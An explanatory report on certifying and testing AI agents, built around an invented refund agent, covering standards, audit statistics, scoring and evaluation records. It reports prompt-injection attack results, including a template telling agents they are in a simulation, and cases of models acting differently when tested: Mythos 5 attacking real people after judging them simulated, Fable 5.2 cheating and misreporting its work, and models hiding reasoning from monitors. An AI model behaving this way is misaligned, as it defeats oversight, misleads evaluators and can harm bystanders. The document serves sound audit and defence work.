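ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001 but covers how a company governs its AI. The company assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. As with ISO/IEC 27001, certification takes two stages and normally lasts three years.

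The refund agent's vendor might meet the standard by showing that it had considered how wrongful refusals affect shoppers, chosen a way to reduce them, and followed its own plan. The auditor would not have to test the agent itself. A vendor with good procedures is more likely to notice that its agent is overpaying refunds, but it can hold the certificate even while the agent is overpaying.

Sensiba describes the two standards as complementary, with ISO/IEC 42001 covering a company's governance and AIUC-1 covering the performance of a particular agent. Schellman agrees, and suggests starting with ISO/IEC 42001 if a company has mature AI governance and with AIUC-1 if its technical safeguards are stronger. Both firms sell audits for both standards, so they gain when a client buys two. But Zeltser also tells buyers to look for both certificates, because neither standard covers both the agent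 and the management around it.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the stronger outside supervision. For example, Intercom's *Building trust through responsible AI* reports that Schellman audited the company for its certificate under accreditation from ANAB. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Unless a vendor holds both certificates, a buyer has to choose between a well-supervised one that covers only management and a newer one that covers the agent's behaviour.

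### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs the STAR Registry, a public list in which companies document their security and privacy controls. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI services. Some entries are based on a company's own answers to a questionnaire and others on an outside audit, so a customer who finds a vendor in the registry still has to check which kind of entry it has.

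The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* asks auditors of AI products to confirm that an independent audit takes place at least every 12 months and to look for records of simulated attacks by independent specialists. Auditors who follow these guidelines review the results of other people's tests, whereas AIUC-1 certification includes new tests. The guidelines also call for audits after significant changes, which would help if the refund agent's vendor replaced the agent's model mid-year.

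Since July 2026, companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add its trustmark to their STAR Registry entries, according to *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026). One example is Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), the entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching. Anyone can look up such an entry, including a shopper who would never see a SOC 2 report. However, the Cloud Security Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so the trustmark confirms that a company holds the certificate but adds little evidence about the standard's quality.

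### AIUC's several roles

The main dispute about AIUC-1 concerns the number of jobs that AIUC does itself. Other schemes divide them among more organisations.

| Task | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AIUC, with outside contributors | ISO and IEC | AICPA |
| Approves the auditors | AIUC | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB | US state boards, which license CPA firms |
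| Audits the controls | An approved firm such as Schellman | A certification body | A CPA firm |
| Attacks the agent | AIUC | Not required | Not required |
| Issues the document | AIUC | The certification body | The CPA firm |
| Sells related insurance | AIUC | No one within the scheme | No one within the scheme |

Contributors to AIUC's standard include MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and Stanford's trustworthy AI lab, and a consortium of more than 250 security leaders backs it, according to Sensiba. AIUC has also approved more auditors. Coalfire (2026) received provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November.

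Zeltser considers AIUC's multiple roles the most important issue with the certificate. AIUC earns money when more companies adopt its standard, decides which companies pass, and sells the insurance that passing makes possible. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies they rate. He thinks those fees were one reason ratings were too generous before the 2008 crash.

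According to Schellman, AIUC also helps the vendor close its gaps before testing the result, so its testers may be judging safeguards that their own colleagues recommended. ISO's rules forbid certification bodies from advising clients whose management systems they certify. The separate auditor provides some protection, but AIUC approves that auditor and runs the attacks without the auditor's involvement.

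AIUC's founders reply that insuring agents gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. The same argument appears in the notes to the podcast episode, along with the detail that the insurance goes through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside audits and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence in many places at once. This warning also applies to AIUC-1, because a gap in AIUC's scenarios could leave the same weakness in every certified agent.

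The founders' argument is somewhat convincing. An insurer pays when a careless customer causes a covered loss, whereas a rating agency did not have to pay investors when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. An insurer also sees the claims, which auditors rarely do, and can use them to write better tests.

But the argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If other insurers at Lloyd's pay most of the claims and AIUC earns a fee on each policy, it gains from selling more policies and loses little when one leads to a claim. AIUC also pays no claims for a certified vendor that doesn't buy its insurance. Even when a vendor is insured, the insurer can respond to a weak agent by raising the premium or excluding a risk, which protects the insurer but not a shop that sees only the certificate.

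Some errors would also cost an insurer almost nothing. If the refund agent wrongly rejects valid claims, the shop saves money, and few shoppers will sue over a $60 coat. An insurer therefore has much less reason to care about an agent that pays too little than about one that pays too much.

The insurance contracts would help settle the dispute because they specify who pays for which losses. AIUC's failure figures would also help, especially how often a quarterly retest leads it to suspend a certificate. The first-time failure rate is harder to interpret, because a rate near zero could mean that the tests are easy or that AIUC's staff had already helped the vendors fix their agents.

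Insurance claims data would be the most direct evidence of whether certification reduces losses, but they will take time to accumulate. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified agents caused an insured loss each year, a researcher would need a year of data on about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AIUC-1 is still young, and UiPath's certificate is not due for its first renewal until March 2027. Careful vendors may also be more likely to seek certification, in which case certified agents would cause fewer losses even if certification had no effect.

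An independent laboratory could get an answer sooner by attacking a random sample of certified agents with scenarios AIUC has never seen and counting the serious weaknesses AIUC missed. If the founders are right about insurance, the laboratory should find few in the agents AIUC insures, and perhaps more in those it has certified but not insured. If it found many in both groups, Zeltser's concern would look justified.

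## What tests of an agent's behaviour can show

To test the refund agent, AIUC or an independent laboratory has to build a simulation of the shop, write emails and attacks, run the agent on them many times and score what it does. This gives a failure rate for those emails. The shop wants to know how often the agent will fail on next month's emails, and estimating that from the test result requires assumptions that a buyer can check.

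### Building and running the test

Because a tester can't experiment with real customers' money, the test environment needs a database of invented orders, an inbox, and a payment system that records refunds without paying them. The tester also has to reset everything between tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that left the correct answers in the computer's memory, where the agent under test could read them. For the refund agent, a payment left over from the previous task could make a valid claim look like a duplicate.

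The tester needs to work out the correct outcome of each task beforehand. If the shop allows returns for 30 days, the agent should give a full refund for a $480 coat returned on day 20 and nothing for the same coat on day 85. An agent should also be unable to pass without the ability that the test is meant to measure, which Zhu and colleagues call task validity. They found that the airline-service tasks in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, lacked this property. Some of these tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the set, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A refund test made up mostly of fraudulent claims would have the same flaw, because an agent that never paid anybody would score very well. The tester has to include plenty of valid claims and count wrongful refusals as failures.

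The model's output is partly random, so the tester should run the agent on each email several times and report how often it fails on that email. An email that fools the agent one time in ten will still cost the shop money.

Scoring has to cover actions as well as words. An agent can write "I'm afraid we can't refund this order" and issue the refund anyway. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used two scorers for most of the scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model graded whether the agent's final message concealed the attack. A program scoring the refund agent would compare the payment log with the correct amount. It should also look for changes nobody asked for, because an agent that refunds the coat correctly and then overwrites the shopper's address has still failed.

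The tester should set the pass mark before seeing any results, and it can differ by type of failure. A shop might let its agent wrongly refuse up to 2% of valid refund claims and grant up to 1% of expired ones, but allow no payment above $500 without approval. A stricter pass mark requires more tests.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent fails on a fraction *p* of all emails, and the tester draws *n* emails independently from the same stream. The agent handles any one email correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so it handles all *n* correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean result is very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and solving for *p* gives

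*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the bound. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone don't show that.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 11,300 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
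| 299 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 330 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |

The first row applies to the SOC 2 auditor who picked 25 of the vendor's 140 prompt changes. If a second engineer approved all 25, the formula still allows a failure rate of about 11%, or some 15 unapproved changes among the 140. The exact figure is 14, because the auditor drew from a short list without picking any change twice. The sample alone supports only a modest claim, but auditors usually have other evidence, such as the settings of the software that handles approvals.

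If an agent passed all of 900 independent tests, its failure rate would probably be below about 0.33%. That could still mean about 330 failures in 100,000 tasks, which would cost a large retailer about $13,000 at $40 per failure. KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests of its certified platform but didn't give the results, so outsiders can't apply this calculation to it.

Even if the agent passes all 900 tests, the result may support a weaker conclusion than the formula suggests. If the tester divided the tests equally among invented facts, harmful content, data leaks and prompt injection, each risk got 225 tests, and the bound for each is 1.3%. The tests may also overlap. If the tester wrote 30 scenarios with 30 small variations of each, and the agent tends to pass or fail all the variations of a scenario together, the set provides closer to the evidence of 30 tests than of 900. The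 bound for 30 tests is 9.5%.

A tester who does find failures can calculate a bound in a similar way. If an agent pays 6 of 200 claims it was forbidden to pay, the observed failure rate is 3%, but the true rate could be nearly 6%.

### When the tests don't resemble the work

The bound applies only to the stream of emails the tester sampled from. Testers usually write their own emails, which tend to be tidier than real ones. A real shopper may complain about two orders at once, attach the wrong photograph, or answer a question from three weeks ago. An agent can therefore fail on 0.3% of the tester's emails and 4% of the shop's, even if the bound was calculated correctly.

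OpenAI researchers have tried to close this gap by building tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the number of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the model's behaviour after release. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible. Forecasts from a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them were right 54% of the time.

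The forecasts could still be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a habit they call "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, and think better engineering could remove many of them. Rare failures are a harder problem, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of one million.

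An auditor could use the same method on the refund agent by replaying last quarter's emails, with names removed, against the order records as they stood on each day. This is difficult because the order system has to return what it would have returned at the time. Williams and colleagues had the same problem with coding agents inside OpenAI and used a second language model to simulate the tools. At first, another model that compared real and simulated runs picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood then and past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

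### Attackers who adapt

A fraudster looks for one email that fools the agent and then sends it repeatedly, so the agent's failure rate on a random sample of ordinary emails is a poor guide to the damage he can do.

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition in prompt injection, with help from several AI developers and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in simulated settings, including online shopping, healthcare, finance and coding. In each scenario, a user asked the agent for something harmless, and the participant controlled one piece of material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it in its reply to the user.

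Every model failed sometimes. Attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and on 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but the average also includes many attempts by people with limited skill. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the percentages as measures of security in real use.

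Even a 0.5% success rate for attacks may be unsafe, because emails cost nothing to send. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a fraudster would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts. In practice, the successes cluster in certain scenarios. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, no participant got past Opus 4.5, and persistence might achieve nothing in those. A shop would want to know which kind of scenario its refund agent resembles, and it can't learn that from an overall percentage.

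The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, between 44% and 81% of the time depending on the model. Attackers succeeded in 21 scenarios with minor variations of a single template, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Testers will therefore learn more by starting with attacks that have worked on strong models than with attacks on weak ones.

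*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures how much an injection attack's success rate changes when the attack is adapted to the agent. For each of 1,024 tasks, the researchers first tried a prewritten injection on seven agents. These fixed attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of the tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then revised each attack in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all.

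| Agent's model | Success of fixed attacks | Success after adaptation | Success after adaptation when the attack had to change something in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

A tester who stopped after the fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 would have seen about five successes in 1,024 tasks and calculated an upper bound of roughly 1% on the success rate. But an attacker with 64 attempts succeeded on 65% of the same tasks. The last column matters most for the refund agent, because issuing a refund changes the shop's systems, whereas many of the other attacks only altered the agent's answer.

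Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that groups of AI agents sharing notes could still find working injections against the most robust models. Safeguards outside the model look more promising. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a separate program that restricts the agent's tool calls cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around the program succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But that attack was written by hand from one template, which is a much weaker test than 64 rounds of revision.

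A report on attacks should describe the attackers' effort. If it gives only the share of attacks blocked, such as 99.5%, a buyer can't tell how hard the testers tried. A more useful report would state, for example, that three testers worked for ten days, made 4,000 attempts and got their first wrongful refund on attempt 212. AIUC-1's quarterly retests let testers try again, and are most useful if the testers bring new attacks and revise them as they go.

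### Models that recognise a test

The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. But a model may be able to recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

Tests are often easy to spot. Williams and colleagues gave a model the records of runs and asked it to label each as a test or real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every traditional kind of test, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. An email to the refund agent from "Jane Doe, 123 Test Street" would be a similar clue.

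The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. It found that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that evaluators were reading that text.

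A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the results are worthless. Researchers have measured how this suspicion affects behaviour in several ways, and their results conflict.

Auditors fear that agents will behave better when they know they are being tested, and an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat, then added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, where the share fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

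*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real work.

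A model can also become more reckless when it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A vendor that dismissed a wrongful refund in a test because "the agent knew the customer was fake" would ignore this advice, since the agent could reach the same conclusion about a real customer.

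An auditor therefore can't correct for an agent's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. But the auditor can measure the problem for a particular agent. The auditor could mix test emails with real ones, ask a model to pick out the tests, and rewrite those it finds. In the study by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of awareness in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. The auditor could also run half the emails with a line announcing a test and see whether the failure rate changes.

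Reading a model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model could presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers can look for signs of awareness inside the model, which few outside auditors can do, but finding them doesn't show how awareness affects the model's behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

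### Errors in scoring

A person or program has to decide whether each run failed. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found scoring flaws in seven. On one benchmark of freelance programming, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Scorers can also be too harsh. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a computer-use benchmark in which broken scoring code understated agents' performance by 28% in one section.

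Simple programs that score an agent's behaviour can misread it. A program that searches the agent's email for "eligible for a refund" will also count "not eligible for a refund". Human checking doesn't remove every error either. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, uses tests that people had reviewed by hand, yet wrong repairs could pass them. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 places in its ranking were incorrect.

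Language models cope better with varied wording. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), a model that graded data-analysis answers recognised 70 of 72 correct ones and accepted no wrong ones. However, each of those answers was a single number, and it is harder to judge whether an agent's refusal letter misled a shopper. An AI scorer may also obey malicious instructions hidden in a receipt it reads, so Zhu and colleagues want evidence that such scorers can resist hostile input.

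A plausible explanation can mislead a human reviewer. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because Fable 5.2's account of its own work was convincing. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported the numbers in its code. Someone who scores the refund agent from its own summaries could make the same mistake, which is another reason to start from the payment log.

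If the scorer misses some failures, the tester divides the bound by the share of failures that the scorer catches. For example, if the scorer catches only half of all failures, the bound after 900 clean tests doubles from 0.33% to 0.66%. AISI checked its automated monitor for cheating by models against examples that people had identified. It presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

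False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the refund agent makes 50 wrong payments in 10,000 test runs, and the scorer catches 45 of them but also flags 1% of the correct runs. It will report about 145 failures, of which about 100 will be correct runs. The vendor will soon find these false alarms because it has a strong reason to dispute them. Nobody has a similar reason to look for the five missed failures, so the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the runs that the scorer passed.

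## What an evaluation record contains and when it expires

A failure rate from a test applies to one version of an agent, with particular tools and limits. The evaluation record lists what the auditor tested, the version and setting, the result, and how long the result holds. A shop that sees only "900 tests, no failures" can't tell whether the agent that passed is the one the vendor is selling.

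### The fields of a usable record

A record has to identify the agent precisely enough for another tester to set up the same one. It needs the release number, the dated version of the underlying model, and the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), because the vendor may change the product every week under the same name. *Model Lifecycle Management*, a security checklist from the non-profit OWASP, also includes a check that companies list fallback models. The refund agent might switch to a cheaper model at busy times, and a test on a quiet afternoon would not cover that model.

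An agent's tools and permissions matter as much as its model. AIUC uses the term "operating envelope" for the tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which an organisation has approved an agent to work. If the organisation goes beyond that envelope, it is running an unaudited agent.

The record should also describe the test environment and name the criteria, including the version of any standard used, because standards can change often. AIUC-1, for example, changes every quarter. The record should give results as counts, because a failure rate of 0% means little without the number of tests.

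Exceptions include gaps in the evidence as well as failures. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends that each important piece of evidence come with three facts: whether the auditor finished observing, which population the evidence came from, and what the auditor left out and why. The paper cites a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. An auditor of the refund agent would have the same problem if the payment log export stopped at 10,000 rows.

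Readers also need to know who the auditor is, what access they had and who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that described a conflict of interest could still get full marks.

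The record should also include incidents that happen after the test, so somebody has to keep it up to date. AIUC recommends naming an accountable owner and giving a current status, such as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment.

### A record for the refund agent

This record is invented, but a real one could be about as short.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, release 4.2, as configured for one online shop |
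| Model | Model A, version of 10 June 2026, no fallback |
| System prompt | Prompt and returns policy of 28 August 2026, with a digital fingerprint of the text |
| Tools and permissions | Reads emails and orders; issues refunds up to $500; staff decide on larger ones |
| Test environment | Copy of the shop's order system with invented orders, 1–14 September 2026 |
| Criteria | Pays at most 1% of expired claims; refuses at most 2% of valid claims; never pays more than $500 without approval |
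| Results | Paid 3 of 1,000 expired claims (upper bound 0.8%); refused 11 of 1,000 valid claims (upper bound 1.8%); paid nothing above $500 in 600 attempts, and code in the payment system blocks such payments |
| Attacks | Three testers made 4,000 attempts in ten days and got 9 wrongful refunds, all with text hidden in receipts; none of the 9 attacks worked after repairs |
| Exceptions | No tests of emails in languages other than English, or of claims above $500 that staff would normally decide |
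| Auditor | Independent testing firm, paid by the vendor, with no other work for it |
| Incidents since | 2 October: 14 late refunds after the shop mistyped its return deadline; corrected the next day |
| Expiry | 14 March 2027 |
| Retest triggers | New model, material change to the prompt, new tool, higher refund limit, or an incident costing more than $5,000 |

The agent meets the criteria for expired and valid claims because even the upper bounds are below the permitted rates. The $500 finding is based on the code as well as the tests, because the criteria allow no failures of this kind and 600 clean attempts would still leave an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate.

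### After a new model and a higher limit

Suppose that on 20 November the vendor moves the agent to Model B and the shop raises the refund limit to $2,000. The record hasn't reached its expiry date, but both changes are on its list of triggers.

| Finding | With the new model | With the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system enforces the limit | Survives, because this code doesn't depend on the model | The auditor has to confirm the new figure |
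| The agent pays few expired claims | Lapses | Survives for claims up to $500 |
| The agent refuses few valid claims | Lapses | Survives for claims up to $500 |
| The nine repaired attacks no longer work | Lapses, unless the repair is in ordinary code | Survives, but a new attack could now steal $2,000 |

If the prompt also mentions the limit, the shop has changed the prompt too, and even the results for small claims need rechecking. The old results still apply to the old version, so they are useful if the vendor goes back to Model A.

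An agent's evaluation results can't simply carry over when its model is replaced, even if the new model is better overall. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), researchers put agents in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help them hit a performance target, then replaced each model with its successor and changed nothing else. The share of runs with misconduct rose in four of nine model families and fell in five. It rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20. Only these two changes were clearly larger than sampling error, and artificial scenarios don't measure how often agents break rules in real use, but the researchers' conclusion that a successor may be less safe is well supported.

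A new model can also make an agent worse at its job. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), one coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.0% to 71.2% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, while a simpler agent lost only 1.2 points. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that after a research assistant's developers switched to a different family of models, their software added stray markers to about 3% of tool names, and the model then sent malformed requests to its tools. In a refund agent, a fault like this could put an order number in the field for the amount.

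### Expiry dates and retest triggers

Triggers deal with changes that somebody notices, so a record also has an expiry date to limit the damage from unreported changes, such as a new kind of fraud or a gradual shift in what shoppers write about.

AIUC's list of triggers covers changes in data sources, memory, monitoring, suppliers, and the scale and purpose of use, as well as changes in the model, prompts, tools and permissions. A change of purpose can matter even if the software stays the same. In the benchmark on misconduct, two scenarios involved nearly identical steps, but models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and misbehaved in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A shop that starts using its refund agent for warranty claims should therefore retest it.

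Retesting everything after each change would be expensive. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment if the organisation can show which parts the change doesn't affect. If the agent's claim limit rises from $500 to $2,000, for example, the auditor could test only claims between those amounts. But after a change of model, it is hard to show that any of the agent's decisions are unaffected.

A cheap way to find affected decisions is to run the old and new versions on the same requests. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for a request:

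*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to staff. If Model B changes the outcome for 60 of the 2,000 test claims, *D* is about 3%, and somebody should read those 60 cases. Some may be improvements. Because outputs are partly random, the tester should also run the old version twice to see how much it differs from itself. The measure would miss an agent that used to refund $48 and now refunds $480, since both outcomes count as paying, so the tester still has to check the amounts.

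This only works if the auditor hears about the change. *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets the notice rules for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Routine changes, such as patches, need no notice. The provider must tell the parties concerned within 10 business days after an "adaptive" change, which takes some planning but adds no significant new security risk. A "transformative" change, which alter's the service's risks, requires notice at least 30 business days before work starts, again at least 10 days before, and twice afterwards. Providers must publish the notices in machine-readable form and keep them available for 12 months.

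The refund agent's vendor could adopt these rules but put model changes in a stricter class. FedRAMP lists adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, which makes sense if the main concern is where government data goes. But a shop under the same rule might not learn about Model B until two weeks after the model began paying refunds.

A vendor can avoid surprises from model updates by staying on a fixed model version, which FINOS's *Model Version Drift* recommends and calls "pinning". EU law has its own trigger for reassessment, "substantial modification", and officials were still writing guidelines on it in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

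An expiry date also needs a consequence. In Britain, a digital identity service drops off a public government register if its certificate lapses. The government's *You should plan to renew your certification sooner than you think* (2025) tells providers they can renew up to 60 days early without losing the remaining time. A register of agents could work the same way, so that a shop wouldn't have to ask the vendor whether a record had lapsed.

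### Tying the record to the running agent

The fingerprint in the refund agent's record is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the prompt produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly write a different prompt with the same hash. The vendor can publish the hash without revealing the prompt. The auditor can add a digital signature, which lets anyone confirm that the record came from the auditor and that nobody has altered it since.

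A signature protects the record, but someone still has to compare the record with the agent in use. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the model, the tools and a hash of the prompt against approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. Its designers tested the monitor only in a simulation, where the check runs once as a request enters the system. A vendor that controls the monitor could report the approved hash while running another prompt.

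Secure hardware makes such cheating harder. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that the computer's owner can't easily tamper with and that can sign a statement about the code running inside it. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted tests. The hardware runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the result. When a customer later uses the model in this hardware, the hardware checks the model's hash again and stops if it doesn't match.

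The customer also needs to know which hashes count as approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency sign a list of approved hashes and put the list in a public log when the agency adopts its policy. The agency then can't change the list and claim that the new version was the original.

These methods are hard to apply to the refund agent, because its vendor has no copy of the model and only sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider could secretly substitute another model, and could even recognise test questions and send those to the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, and can detect a provider that diverts a small share of requests. This evidence is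 statistical and weaker than a matching hash.

Hashes also cover only what somebody measures. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent in secure hardware can still acquire new tools unnoticed, and proposes adding a hash of the tool list to the agent's certificate. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a safety package that silently loaded only some of its rules. Its name and version were correct, so checking only those would have missed the problem.

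Even a perfect match shows only that the audited agent is running. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), secure hardware can link a particular outcome to a particular system, but a third party can't rerun the model and expect the same output. If the audited refund agent wrongly pays 0.3% of expired claims, it will keep doing so even when every hash matches.

### Grading an audit's independence

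The record names the auditor, but a buyer also has to judge how independent the audit was. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, first published in September 2026, grades independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model family, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
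| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, by editing the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing an entry before it enters the log |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays | No AI component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

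The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved good opinion needs to defeat only one protection. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 overall if it used the agent's model to review reports the agent wrote about itself.

The middle scale is the newest idea. Auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI, and a hidden instruction that fools the refund agent may also fool an auditing agent built on the same model. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

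*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two, which implies a correlation of 0.44. Buying models from different companies therefore helps less than one might expect, and they recommend ordinary code for the most important checks.

The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and their tools, maps who pays and instructs whom, traces shared components, collects and grades the evidence, and tests the agent's behaviour. A named person, never an AI system, then decides on the opinion, and the report gives all three grades. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the middle grade can't exceed 1.

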